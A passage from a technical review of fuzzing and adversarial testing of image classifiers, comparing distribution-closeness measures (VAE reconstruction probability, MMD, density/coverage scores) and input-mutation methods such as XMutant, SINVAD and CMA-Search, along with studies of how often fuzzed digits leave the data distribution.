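Both of the previous measures use distance as a stand-in for density. A VAE offers another stand-in, based on how well it can rebuild an input. The method comes from An and Cho (2015), in *Variational Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection using Reconstruction Probability*. They train the VAE only on normal data and score a new input x in three steps:

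1. The encoder, the half of the VAE that compresses inputs, turns x into a probability distribution q(z|x) over the latent variables z.
2. The tester draws L sets of latent variables, z₁ to z_L, from that distribution.
3. For each set, the decoder, which rebuilds inputs, gives a mean and a variance for every pixel. The tester computes how probable the original x is under these values and averages the results.

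In logarithms, the score is

R(x) = (1/L) × Σ log p(x | z_l),

and if the pixels follow normal distributions with means mᵢ and variances vᵢ,

log p(x | z) = −½ Σ [(xᵢ − mᵢ)² / vᵢ + log(2πvᵢ)].

A low score indicates an anomaly. The formula divides each error by a variance, so the same error lowers the score more where the VAE predicts a smaller variance. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an error of 0.1 subtracts 12.5 from the score if the decoder's standard deviation for that pixel is 0.02, but only 0.125 if it is 0.2. Faint noise on a reliably black background can therefore lower the score sharply.

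The reconstruction probability is not the density of x. A VAE's training maximizes a lower bound on the log density,

log p(x) ≥ E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over latent variables drawn from q(z|x). R(x) estimates only this first term. The KL term measures how far the latent variables for x depart from p(z), the distribution that the VAE assumes for them in general. An input with very unusual latent variables can thus still get a good score if the decoder rebuilds it accurately.

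An and Cho argue that a probability makes the threshold more objective, since 1 percent means the same for any data. But for continuous pixel values the decoder gives a density, whose size depends on the units and the number of pixels, so testers still need a threshold for each dataset. Dola (2023), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Deep Generative Models*, chooses the threshold using a second dataset of different categories as the invalid data. She tries a range of thresholds and keeps the one with the highest F-measure, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. If the valid data are digits and the invalid data are clothing, for example, the chosen threshold separates digits from clothing well but may not be the best one for separating digits from slightly altered digits.

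### MMD and energy distance

The remaining measures compare two sets of inputs, such as 1,000 ordinary images and 1,000 fuzzed ones. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two inputs. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / (2σ²)),

where ‖x − y‖ is the L2 distance. It equals 1 for identical inputs and approaches 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are independent draws from the first distribution and y and y′ from the second, then

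MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)].

Suppose the average similarity is 0.62 within the ordinary set, 0.60 within the fuzzed set and 0.55 between the two. The squared MMD is then 0.62 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. If both sets came from the same distribution, similarity within and between them would be equal on average, and the result would be close to zero.

*A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) shows that with a Gaussian kernel, the MMD between two distributions is zero only if they are identical. Less flexible kernels lack this property. For instance, a polynomial kernel of degree two cannot distinguish distributions that have the same mean and variance but differ in how often extreme values occur. In practice, how well a test with the Gaussian kernel works depends on the choice of σ. If σ is far too small, all distinct inputs have a similarity near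 0, and if it is far too large, all have a similarity near 1. In either case, a test with a limited sample may miss a real difference.

Energy distance replaces similarity with distance:

energy distance = 2 E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − x′‖ − E‖y − y′‖.

*Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) shows that energy distance is equivalent to MMD with a kernel built from distances. Energy distance has no σ to set and, like MMD, is zero only for identical distributions.

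With many features and few inputs, however, energy distance becomes much less informative. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, derive an approximation for this case. Let T₁ and T₂ be the total variances of the two distributions, added up over all features, and let Δ be the L2 distance between their means. Then

energy distance ≈ 2√(T₁ + T₂ + Δ²) − √(2T₁) − √(2T₂).

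This formula does not include correlations between features. A fuzzer could preserve each feature's mean and variance but destroy the correlations in data with hundreds of pairs of features like height and arm span. The approximation would then give exactly zero, although many of the fuzzed inputs would have very large Mahalanobis distances. The result assumes that dependence among the features is fairly weak overall, which may not hold for neighboring pixels in an image.

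### The "density" and "coverage" scores

Naeem and colleagues designed two scores for generated images, one for realism and one for variety. They call them density and coverage, but neither is the density of a probability distribution or the coverage signal that guides a fuzzer. Both scores start by drawing a ball around each real input, just large enough to reach its k-th nearest neighbor among the other real inputs. For N real inputs and M generated ones:

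- density score = (number of balls that contain each generated input, added up over all generated inputs) / (k × M)
- coverage score = (real inputs whose ball contains at least one generated input) / N

If the two sets come from the same distribution, the expected density score is exactly 1. The expected coverage score depends on the sizes of the sets:

expected coverage = 1 − [(N − 1) × … × (N − k)] / [(M + N − 1) × … × (M + N − k)].

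If real and generated inputs come from the same distribution, the expected coverage with k = 5 nearest neighbors is about 0.969 for 10,000 inputs on each side. With 10,000 real inputs and only 1,000 generated ones, it is about 0.38, so a low coverage score may be due to a small set of fuzzed inputs.

The density score can hide bad inputs because it has no upper limit. *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (Salvy, Talbot and Thirion, 2025) gives an example with k = 2 and three generated inputs. Two lie in three balls each and each contribute 3/2, while the third lies in none. The average is 1, which looks ideal. A fuzzer that made thousands of near-copies of a few typical seeds could get a high density score in the same way, despite very low coverage. The coverage score ignores how many inputs fall in each ball, so a few well-placed inputs can count as covering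 a crowded region.

*Position: All Current Generative Fidelity and Diversity Metrics are Flawed* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested these and ten similar scores on artificial data. In some high-dimensional tests, the density score reached about 200 for two different distributions, compared with about 1 for matching ones. In another test, the two sets differed greatly in one feature and matched in many others, and none of the scores detected the difference properly. Räisä and colleagues suspect that the matching features hide the difference when the scores combine all the features into one distance. This matters for fuzzing because a mutation may change only a few features.

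Salvy and colleagues propose to fix this by capping each generated input's contribution to the density score at 1 and each ball's radius at the median radius. In the three-input example, capping the contributions alone lowers the score to 2/3. After further calibration, a score of 0.8 is supposed to mean that the set is as realistic as one with 80 percent good inputs and 20 percent bad ones.

### A classifier as a two-sample test

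Another way to compare two sets is to train a classifier to tell them apart. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) label one set 0 and the other 1, shuffle them together, train a classifier on part of the mixture, and measure its accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same distribution, accuracy should stay near 50 percent.

The classifier gives each input a score, so testers can also calculate the AUC:

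AUC = (pairs in which the fuzzed input scores higher + ½ × ties) / (all pairs of one fuzzed and one ordinary input).

If three ordinary images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 and three fuzzed ones score 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9, the fuzzed image scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUC is 0.89. Unlike accuracy, the AUC uses the full ranking and needs no cutoff between the two classes.

The classifier can learn which features matter, but it needs examples of fuzzed inputs. A high AUC for one fuzzer's outputs may not carry over to another's. The classifier may also rely on an irrelevant difference, such as rounding that the fuzzer applied when it saved its images. An AUC near 0.5 shows only that this classifier, with this amount of training data, found no usable difference.

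If mutants of the same seed appear in both the training and test sets, the classifier can recognize the seed instead of learning what fuzzing does, so testers should keep all mutants of a seed on the same side of the split. The usual error rates of two-sample tests also assume independent inputs. A thousand mutants of ten seeds provide much less information than a thousand separate images, so treating them as independent can greatly overstate the statistical significance of a difference.

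### Judging a batch and judging one input

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, but a detector in use has to judge each input on its own, often before the next one arrives. A difference between two sets can be beyond doubt and still be nearly useless for judging a single input.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab give a formula for the chance that their test detects a real difference. For n test inputs, a false-alarm rate α and a classifier with accuracy ½ + ε, it is approximately

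Φ((ε√n − ½Φ⁻¹(1 − α)) / √(¼ − ε²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose the classifier is right 55 percent of the time and α is 5 percent. With 100 test inputs, the test detects the difference about 26 percent of the time, and with 1,000 inputs about 94 percent. The classifier is no better in the second case, and it still gets 45 of every 100 individual inputs wrong.

Batch tests can also miss individual inputs that a detector that scores each input separately would catch easily. If a fraction *a* of a batch is fuzzed and the rest is ordinary, the squared MMD between the batch's distribution and the ordinary one is *a*² times its value for a fully fuzzed batch. With 10 percent fuzzed inputs, it is 1 percent of that value. A single very abnormal image among a thousand ordinary ones barely changes the squared MMD, although the image's Mahalanobis distance might be very large.

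Shrinking the batch to one input does not turn MMD into a new kind of detector. The unbiased estimate that Gretton and colleagues give needs at least two inputs on each side. Their biased estimate does work for a single input y, but with a Gaussian kernel it reduces to

MMD² = constant − 2 × (average similarity of y to the training inputs).

This is a simple density estimate for y, and it needs a threshold based on how ordinary single inputs score.

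Detectors that judge one input at a time can also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a detector catches 95 percent of fuzzed inputs, wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary ones, and receives 100,000 inputs, of which 100 are fuzzed. It catches 95 of the fuzzed inputs but also flags 4,995 ordinary ones, so fewer than 2 percent of its alarms are correct. The AUC does not reflect this problem because it does not depend on how common fuzzed inputs are.

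## Ways to keep mutated inputs near the data

A fuzzer can measure closeness while it searches and discard any mutant that moves too far. It can also mutate properties such as the outline of a digit or the position of a camera, rather than individual pixels, so that it cannot generate most meaningless images. Each of these methods controls only some kinds of closeness.

### Limits on pixels and features

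Many testers cap the L∞ distance from the seed, which is the largest change to any one pixel. The gradient-based attacks in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) could change a pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 0.3 on MNIST, 16/255 (about 0.06) on CIFAR-10 and 8/255 (about 0.03) on photographs of house numbers.

In *Hierarchical Distribution-Aware Testing of Deep Learning*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022) assume that any two images with different correct labels are at least 2r apart, and they cap each mutant's distance from its seed at r. A mutant within this cap is at least as close to its seed as to any image with another label, so its correct label has probably not changed. They set r to 0.1 for MNIST, a third of the cap above, and to 0.03 for CIFAR-10 and house numbers. Testers can only measure the distance between differently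 labelled images in a finite collection, though, and such images may be closer together outside it.

Such a cap keeps every mutant near its seed and usually preserves the label, but it still allows out-of-distribution images such as the speckled 7.

Tight caps also make undirected mutation much less productive. Huang and colleagues applied the same cap to a coverage-guided fuzzer that added random noise and to projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient and pulls the image back whenever it exceeds the cap. With randomly chosen seeds, 42 percent of the gradient attack's test cases fooled the network on MNIST, and all of them did on CIFAR-10. For the fuzzer, the figures were 0.02 percent and 15 percent.

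Bounded mutation keeps each feature within its own permitted range. This suits tabular data, where the same limit would not make sense for both age and income. Researchers have used it to fuzz models that several organizations train jointly. It prevents any single feature from taking an unusual value but still allows unusual combinations, such as a tall person with short arms.

DeepHunter's limit depends on how many pixels have changed. *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) gives the rule with two settings, α and β, which both lie between 0 and 1:

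- If fewer than α × (number of pixels) have changed, those pixels may take any value from 0 to 255.
- Otherwise, each pixel must change by less than β × 255.

With α at 0.02 and β at 0.2, for example, a fuzzer could change up to 15 of an MNIST image's 784 pixels by any amount, or all of them by less than 51. But 15 white pixels may be enough to close the top of an open 4 so that it reads as a 9, and a change of 50 to every pixel turns a black background visibly gray.

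Rotations and shifts need a separate rule, because even a one-pixel shift turns many pixels from black to white. DeepHunter allows only one such transformation between the original seed and any of its descendants, since small rotations could otherwise accumulate over many rounds of fuzzing until a 6 became a 9. The testing tool in *DeepEvolution* (2019) has a similar restriction, because combining several of these transformations is more likely to produce unrealistic images.

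Xie and colleagues report that, in their best result, 98 percent of DeepHunter's mutants were valid, in that they kept the seed's meaning. This figure is weak evidence of whether the mutants were in-distribution.

### Mutation guided by explanations of the model's decision

Chen, Biagiola and colleagues (2025), in *XMutant*, change the shape of a digit instead of its individual pixels. They choose each change with the help of a heatmap, which scores how much each part of the image influenced the network's answer. For a handwritten digit, XMutant works as follows:

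1. It converts the image into smooth curves that a set of control points defines. One handwritten 3 in the paper has 13 of them.
2. It computes a heatmap H for the network's current answer.
3. It divides the pixels into groups, one around each control point, and gives each point a weight.
4. It picks a control point at random, favoring those with higher weights.
5. It moves that point a short distance toward the "attractor", the heatmap's center of intensity within the group.
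6. It redraws the digit and runs the network on it. If the answer is still right, it starts again from the new digit.

For control point k, the weight and the attractor are

w_k = Σ H(p) / max(1, distance from p to the control point)

c_k = Σ H(p) × p / Σ H(p),

where both sums run over the pixels p in the group. Suppose a group has only two highlighted pixels, one with a heat of 0.9 at a distance of 3 and one with a heat of 0.3 at a distance of 1. Each contributes 0.3 to the weight, which is therefore 0.6. The attractor lies three-quarters of the way from the cooler pixel to the hotter one.

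XMutant uses no coverage signal. It keeps every mutant that the network still classifies correctly, so the heatmap alone steers the search.

Chen and colleagues compared XMutant with DeepJanus, which also moves control points but chooses both the point and the direction at random. They started from about 2,000 MNIST digits that the network classified correctly. After 100 mutations per digit, the best version of XMutant had produced failures from 44 percent of the digits, and DeepJanus from 6 percent. After 1,000 mutations, the figures were 99 and 70 percent.

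Most of the gain came from using the heatmap to choose the direction of the move. When XMutant used the heatmap only to choose the control point and moved that point in a random direction, it reached 7 to 13 percent after 100 mutations, depending on the type of heatmap.

The second comparison was with three methods that use gradients to alter pixels: DLFuzz, DeepXplore and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction increases the network's error. Chen and colleagues calculated the density and coverage scores defined by Naeem and colleagues, with k = 5, from 500 failures per method, using image features from a network trained on ImageNet.

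| Method | Seeds that led to a failure | Seconds per failure | Density score | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XMutant | 74.2% | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| DLFuzz | 60.1% | 0.65 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| FGSM | 43.8% | 0.37 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| DeepXplore | 2.2% | 76.84 | 0.26 | 0.11 |

The paper's table lists DeepXplore's failure rate as 0.02 percent, but the text reports 44 failures from 2,000 seeds, which is 2.2 percent. DeepXplore did badly partly because, in this test, it altered only a patch in the upper-left corner of the image. Its coverage score is also hard to compare with the others. If the reference set consisted of the 2,000 seeds, even 44 inputs drawn directly from the data distribution would be expected to score only about 0.10.

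XMutant has the best scores in every column, so its failures were closer to the data than those of the pixel-based methods. But its density score of 0.38 is still far from the 1 expected for images from the same distribution. The scores are somewhat uncertain because ImageNet features suit MNIST digits poorly.

Chen and colleagues also plotted the features with principal component analysis, which projects points onto the directions in which they vary most. The failures from the pixel-based methods roughly lined up with the real digits along the first direction but were clearly shifted along the second. XMutant's failures mostly overlapped with the real digits and filled some sparse areas between them. This overlap doesn't rule out a difference, because the plot showed only two combinations of each image's 512 features.

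An automatic checker that reconstructs images with a VAE was set to accept about 95 percent of ordinary digits, and it accepted about the same share of XMutant's failures. Its acceptance rate for DeepJanus fell steeply as mutations accumulated, especially after about 200. Ten people also judged samples of the failures. They recognized about 90 percent of XMutant's images as digits, but only about 70 percent as the seed's digit. Roughly a fifth of the images therefore looked like a different digit, and the network may have classified those correctly.

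The checker's result differs from the human one because a mutant can change gradually from an ordinary 4 into an ordinary 9 while looking like a plausible handwritten digit throughout. Such a mutant should pass a test for likelihood under the data distribution. XMutant avoids pixel noise by always drawing smooth strokes, but it does not limit how far the control points can move in total.

The method also needs a suitable way to describe each kind of input. For film reviews, Chen and colleagues replaced influential words with synonyms or added a synonym after them. This produced failures from 76 percent of the reviews, compared with 32 percent for random choices. A poor description can undo the benefit, as when DeepJanus redrew color photographs of house numbers as black-and-white outlines.

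### Search in the latent space of a generative model

A generative model can supply the description automatically. Its generator G turns a list of latent variables z into an image G(z). The fuzzer mutates z instead of the image, so it can only reach images that G can produce.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020), in *SINVAD*, use a VAE for this. For MNIST, its encoder E compresses each image to 400 latent variables. Starting from a test image x₀, Sinvad adds random numbers to E(x₀) to create a population of candidates. It then repeatedly combines and mutates the better ones, using this score for a candidate image x:

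- If the network gives x the same label as x₀, the score is infinite.
- Otherwise, the score is the distance between E(x) and E(x₀).

Lower scores are better, so the search looks for an image that receives a different label from the original but is as similar to it as possible in the VAE's representation.

To test whether the VAE made the images more realistic, Kang and colleagues ran similar searches on pixels and on latent variables. Both searches aimed for the same score on a measure of how unusual an image is for the network. In their example, the pixel search produced an image resembling television static, while the latent search produced a recognizable digit. They also projected the network's activations onto a plane, where images from the latent search lay closer to the training data. These comparisons were mainly illustrations, and Kang and colleagues did not measure how many of Sinvad's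 images were in-distribution.

Sinvad's score also helps explain why people in Riccio and Tonella's test often saw a different digit in its images. The search stops looking for larger changes as soon as it crosses the network's boundary between two labels. If people would draw that boundary in roughly the same place, the resulting image will be ambiguous. Kang and colleagues show one such image, which could be a 4 or a 9.

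Ambiguous images can still be useful for finding a model's weaknesses. Kang and colleagues deliberately mixed up the labels of some 0s and 1s in the training data. As they mixed up more labels, Sinvad became better at turning one digit into the other, and this change appeared well before the error rate on ordinary test images clearly rose.

*Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks* describes a method for larger photographs that uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network generates images while another learns to tell them from real ones. The generator produces an image of a given category from random numbers, so the fuzzer can create new seeds with known labels.

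Dunn and colleagues then alter the generator's internal activations. They change only the first six of its 18 layers, because these control broad features such as shape. Starting with no change, they follow gradients until the classifier gives the wrong answer, keeping the combined size of the changes below a limit. In an earlier experiment by the same group, people judged that about 80 percent of the resulting images kept their original label.

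This limit allows much larger changes than a cap on pixel distance would. If a dog moves across a lawn, many pixels change completely, but the picture still shows a dog. All 1,000 images that Dunn and colleagues measured exceeded common caps for ImageNet (an L∞ distance of 16/255 or an L2 distance of 3).

The GAN's larger changes revealed different faults from those found by altering pixels. Dunn and colleagues created test images that fooled an accurate classifier, then tested them on two other networks trained to resist small pixel changes. These networks correctly classified 56 and 53 percent of the images with altered pixels, but only 27 and 24 percent of the images from the GAN.

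Dunn and colleagues also planted faults in classifiers, and the results show how the generator limits the search. They trained one classifier to recognize oranges by the presence of leaves and lemons by their absence. When the search turned an "orange" into a "lemon", the leaves disappeared in 69 percent of cases. In the other direction, leaves appeared in only 11 percent. They suggest that the generator rarely produced lemons with leaves, so the search had trouble finding images that would have exposed the fault.

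This kind of search can only be as faithful to the data as its generator. If the generator has never learned to produce a 7 with a crossbar, the fuzzer will not test one. If it sometimes produces blurred shapes that no person would write, the fuzzer may find them and count them as failures. A VAE learns from a finite training set, and Kang and colleagues acknowledge that it may represent the space of realistic images poorly.

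Even a good generator produces bad images from unsuitable latent variables. Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling from a VAE's latent space and measuring the Fréchet inception distance between the generated MNIST digits and the training data. This measure compares the means and covariances of image features, and lower values are better. The distance was 0.4 when they sampled mostly from areas where training images were common. When they sampled evenly across the space, it was 13.7 and many images were hard to recognize. A fuzzer therefore needs limits on the latent variables as well as a good generator.

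Even with a limit based on likelihood, a mutation can change an input's true label. Huang and colleagues compared latent sampling with their own method, which uses the latent space only to choose seeds and then mutates pixels. The validity check was again based on how well a VAE reconstructs each image.

| Images | Method | Accepted by the VAE check | Average distance from the seed | Cap that should preserve the label |
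|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Latent sampling | 98.5% | 0.558 | 0.1 |
| MNIST | Chosen seeds, pixel mutation | 99.3% | 0.076 | 0.1 |
| House numbers | Latent sampling | 100% | 0.252 | 0.03 |
| House numbers | Chosen seeds, pixel mutation | 100% | 0.029 | 0.03 |

Latent sampling passed the check almost every time, as expected when a VAE both generates the images and checks them. But the images were about six to eight times as far from their seeds as the cap allows. In one of the paper's examples, a seed image of a 7 produced an image that looked like a 1.

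Huang and colleagues' own method works on two levels. They compress the available images with a VAE and estimate each image's density in the latent space. They also estimate each image's vulnerability by checking how close the network's output for that image is to its output for an image from another category. They put the two values on the same scale, multiply them, and use the highest-ranking images as seeds.

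A genetic algorithm then mutates the pixels of each seed within the cap. At first it selects only for changes that fool the network. Once most candidates do so, it also selects for a smaller mean squared difference from the seed.

On MNIST, the chosen seeds had almost nine times the average density of randomly chosen ones. Using them also raised the share of test cases that fooled the network from 21 to 68 percent. Failures near such seeds are more likely to matter in ordinary use. However, unusual but genuine images, such as digits in a rare handwriting style, receive less testing.

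A mutated input's high density comes mainly from its seed. Huang and colleagues note that generative models capture broad features and tend to filter out small changes to pixels. The density estimate therefore can't show whether the added noise is unusual, and the method relies on the pixel cap to keep the noise small.

### Search over the parameters of a scene

In *In-Distribution Adversarial Attacks on Object Recognition Models Using Gradient-Free Search*, Madan, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) avoid estimating the data distribution by creating the training data themselves. They render objects such as chairs and cars with computer graphics and control every camera and light setting. An earlier version of the paper, *Adversarial examples within the training distribution* (2021), describes the procedure in detail.

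Madan and colleagues rendered about 500,000 training images of objects in 11 categories, drawing the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges. Ten numbers described the camera: three for its position, three for the point it faced, three for which way was up and one for its field of view. Each scene had one to four lights, each described by 11 numbers for its position, direction, size and color. All the objects had the same plain material and the same background, so the network could not use color or surroundings as a shortcut.

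Once the object is fixed, the camera and lighting settings determine the image. The search changes these settings within the ranges used for the training data and renders the scene again without adding noise. The original random process could have produced the new image, so it is in-distribution by construction. The label is also known, because the object has not changed.

The search, called CMA-Search, starts with the settings μ of an image that the network classifies correctly and repeats these steps:

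1. Draw several new sets of settings from a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix C.
2. Render an image from each set and run the network on it.
3. If the network misclassifies an image, stop and return its settings.
4. Otherwise, find the images for which the network was least confident of the correct label, and adjust μ and C toward their settings.

The method stops after 15 rounds if it has not succeeded. It uses the matrix C to learn which combinations of changes are promising, such as moving the camera up while turning it slightly to the left. It needs no gradients. Like a fuzzer, it repeatedly mutates inputs, runs the model and builds on the most promising results, but it is guided by the model's confidence instead of code coverage.

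Changes to the camera caused ResNet18, a common image classifier, to misclassify in 71 percent of cases, with an average change of only 1.8 percent of the available range. Changes to the lighting succeeded in 42 percent of cases, with an average change of 6.5 percent. Across the seven networks in the earlier version of the paper, success rates ranged from 45 to 86 percent for the camera and from 25 to 65 percent for the lighting. The three transformers, a newer type of network, were the most vulnerable to camera changes.

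These networks also made many errors on new random images of the training objects. ResNet18 classified only 75 percent of them correctly, and the best network reached 82 percent. Failures within the distribution were therefore unsurprising, but the more important result is that so many lay very close to images the networks classified correctly. Madan and colleagues found no clear pattern in which camera positions or lighting conditions caused errors, so testers could not simply avoid a few difficult viewpoints.

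A simpler experiment shows that highly accurate networks can also fail on in-distribution inputs. Madan and colleagues generated points in which every coordinate lay between −10 and 10 for one category and between 20 and 40 for the other. They trained networks that were more than 99 percent accurate on new points. Unless the training set was very large, CMA-Search found an in-distribution failure near almost every point it started from. For points with 100 coordinates, adding 20,000 of these failures to a training set of 100,000 points did not lower the search's success rate.

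More training data eventually helped, but the amount needed rose almost a hundredfold between 20 and 100 coordinates, and with 500 coordinates even 10 million points were not enough. Madan and colleagues argue from these results that differences between the training data and the inputs used in an attack alone can't explain adversarial inputs.

The guarantee applies only to the distribution the researchers defined. Plain objects against a constant background are much simpler than ordinary photographs, and some permitted viewpoints may be difficult for people too. For example, a camera directly below a chair might not show enough for anyone to recognize it.

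For real photographs, the researchers had to give up the exact guarantee. They took ImageNet images and used another model to estimate how each scene would look from a slightly different position, leaving out the blurry images it sometimes produced. CMA-Search again found small changes of viewpoint that caused errors, both in ResNet18 and in CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on images and text. The researchers describe these failures as only approximately in-distribution, because nobody knows the exact distribution of ImageNet photographs and the realism of the new views is limited by the model that generated them.

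## How often fuzzed inputs leave the data distribution

For scanned digits and ordinary photographs, testers can only estimate whether a mutated image is in-distribution, using either a model of the data or human judges. The two methods give very different answers. Depending on the model, between under 1 percent and 100 percent of the digits generated by DLFuzz have been classified as out-of-distribution, while people recognized nearly all of them.

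### Estimates from models of the data

Dola and colleagues tested eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on photographs of house numbers. The smallest had 52 neurons and the largest almost 29,000. They generated tests with DeepXplore, DLFuzz and DeepConcolic. DeepXplore and DLFuzz started from 500 test images per dataset. DeepConcolic, which combines runs of the network with a symbolic search for inputs that activate neurons that earlier tests haven't activated, started from a single image and had 12 hours to run.

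A VAE trained on the same images as the networks then scored each test by its reconstruction probability. Tests that scored below a threshold counted as invalid, meaning out-of-distribution. To choose the threshold, the researchers compared the digits with pictures of clothing, and the house numbers with CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles. On these comparison images, the VAE's error rates were at most 1.4 percent for digits and 6.2 percent for house numbers.

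On average, the VAE rejected 42 percent of the generated tests. That average covers very different results:

- DLFuzz: 36 to 46 percent rejected on three MNIST networks, under 1 percent on the fourth, and 9 to 20 percent on the house-number networks.
- DeepXplore on MNIST: over 90 percent rejected when it covered part of the image with a patch, but under 1 percent when it used its "blackout" squares. When it changed the lighting, the share was 94 percent on one network, 63 percent on another and under 1 percent on the remaining two.
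- DeepConcolic: all tests rejected, on all eight networks.

DLFuzz is the only one of the three that its makers present as a fuzzer. Its ranges imply an average rejection rate of between 20 and 25 percent across the eight networks, about half the headline figure. The lighting results also show that how many tests leave the distribution depends on the network as well as the tool. The same change to the same kind of digit gave a rejection rate of 94 percent on one network and almost zero on another, presumably because networks differ in how large a change it takes to make them fail.

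Dola and colleagues also compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests across eight networks, three tools and four coverage signals. In 72 percent of the 96 comparisons, the invalid tests reached at least as much coverage as the valid ones. DeepConcolic had no valid tests, so all 32 of its comparisons count toward that figure. Without them, the paper's tables give 38 of 64, or 59 percent. Of those 38, 27 come from DeepXplore and 11 from DLFuzz, and in five of the 11 neither group reached any coverage.

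The size of the groups explains part of this. Adding tests never lowers coverage, and DeepXplore produced mostly invalid tests on several networks, whereas DLFuzz produced mostly valid ones. A smaller comparison in the same paper uses groups of equal size, the first 100 valid and the first 100 invalid tests from each tool, on a network with 52 neurons. DeepXplore's valid tests activated 36 neurons and its invalid tests 35, while DLFuzz's activated 24 and 23, so coverage did not distinguish valid tests from invalid ones. Together, DeepXplore's 200 tests activated 42 neurons. The researchers treat the increase as an artificial boost from the invalid tests, but they did not check whether another 100 valid tests would have added as much.

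### Steering the search with the same model

If a VAE can reject tests afterwards, it can also guide the search. Dola and colleagues added its score to the quantity that DeepXplore tries to raise:

new objective = DeepXplore's objective + λ × reconstruction probability,

where λ sets how much the VAE's score counts. The search follows the gradient of this sum, and keeps a test only if the network gets it wrong and the score is above the threshold.

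Starting from 200 seeds per collection, this version found 5.6 times as many valid tests as ordinary DeepXplore on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. Neuron coverage from valid tests was at least as high as before on all eight networks.

The VAE that measured this improvement also guided the search. A search that follows the gradient of a score can find images that score well for reasons unrelated to realism, just as it can find images that a classifier mislabels. No one checked, by eye or with a second model, whether the additional tests looked more like real digits.

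For the three original tools, the researchers did use a second generative model, PixelCNN++, which computes the density of an image directly. They set its threshold with the same clothing and CIFAR-10 images, and it made even fewer mistakes than the VAE at telling digits from clothing. It rejected every DLFuzz test on all four MNIST networks, including the one where the VAE had rejected under 1 percent. On house numbers it rejected more than 60 percent of DLFuzz's tests, compared with the VAE's 9 to 20 percent. It rejected fewer of DeepXplore's tests than the VAE did and, like the VAE, all of DeepConcolic's.

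Two models can agree almost perfectly on digits and clothing and still disagree on a slightly noisy digit. The 42 percent is therefore best read as the share of tests to which one model assigned a likelihood below a cutoff chosen for a much easier task. Dola and colleagues conclude that the number of invalid tests depends on the choice of model.

### What people say about the rejected inputs

This VAE check was the stricter of the two checkers that Riccio and Tonella compared with human judgment. The other, SelfOracle, sets its threshold using only the training images, without clothing or other images from outside the dataset. It fits a smooth curve to the training images' reconstruction errors and picks a threshold that, in this study, only 0.01 percent of ordinary images should exceed.

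Adding up the paper's counts over all tools and collections gives 914 images on which the two people agreed:

| People's verdict and checker's verdict | Dola and colleagues' checker | SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|
| Both accepted the image | 603 | 712 |
| People accepted, checker rejected | 216 | 107 |
| People rejected, checker accepted | 55 | 66 |
| Both rejected the image | 40 | 29 |

People agreed with only 40 of the first checker's 256 rejections (16 percent) and with 21 percent of SelfOracle's. Of the 40 shared rejections, 30 were DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers, all of which the first checker had rejected.

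The headline agreement of 78 percent between checkers and people is less impressive given these counts. People accepted 819 of the 914 images, so a checker that accepted every image would have agreed with them 90 percent of the time. The two checkers tested agreed with them on 70 and 81 percent of images. On the ImageNet photographs, both checkers accepted everything, so their agreement rate was the share of those photographs that people accepted.

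People judged an average of 96 percent of the generated MNIST digits valid, and 81 percent of the house numbers. These results are evidence against using the 42 percent to estimate how much testing effort goes into meaningless pictures. The rejected images could still have been out of distribution, because people judged only whether they could recognize them.

Human judgment is also imperfect. The two assessors disagreed on 24 to 32 percent of the house numbers, depending on the tool. Riccio and Tonella dropped these images, which were probably more doubtful than the rest, so the true share of unrecognizable house numbers may be higher.

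Later work has tried to fix the checkers. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems*, Ghobari, Amini and colleagues (2025) worked with a power-line inspection company that wanted to test its software for Canadian weather. The company had used an image-editing model to add rain, fog and snow, at three strengths each, to 847 photographs from South Korea. Some of the edited images were useless because the snow hid the equipment or the model had added objects that weren't in the original.

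Two trained labellers sorted these images with a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers removed the roughly 13 percent on which the labellers differed. Experts then checked the images that had passed, because the labellers could not tell whether a cracked insulator was still visibly cracked. Only 54 percent of the remaining images were valid. An image of a snowy pylon can be plausible and still fail as a test because the defect has disappeared.

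Ghobari and colleagues tested the VAE check more fairly than the earlier studies had, by choosing its threshold on images that people had already labelled instead of on unrelated pictures. It still did worse than a classifier that combined 13 measures of how an altered image differs from the original, including the VAE's error. The classifier was 15 percent more accurate on average across the power-line pictures and a set of altered CIFAR-10 images. A poorly chosen threshold is therefore only part of the problem with the VAE check.

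Average accuracy rose to 97 percent when a person labeled the images the classifier was unsure about, but this can take a lot of labor. People had to label about a fifth of the power-line images to reach 96 percent accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 images, they had to label almost half to reach the same accuracy and 82 percent to reach 99 percent accuracy.

### Failures from generative models

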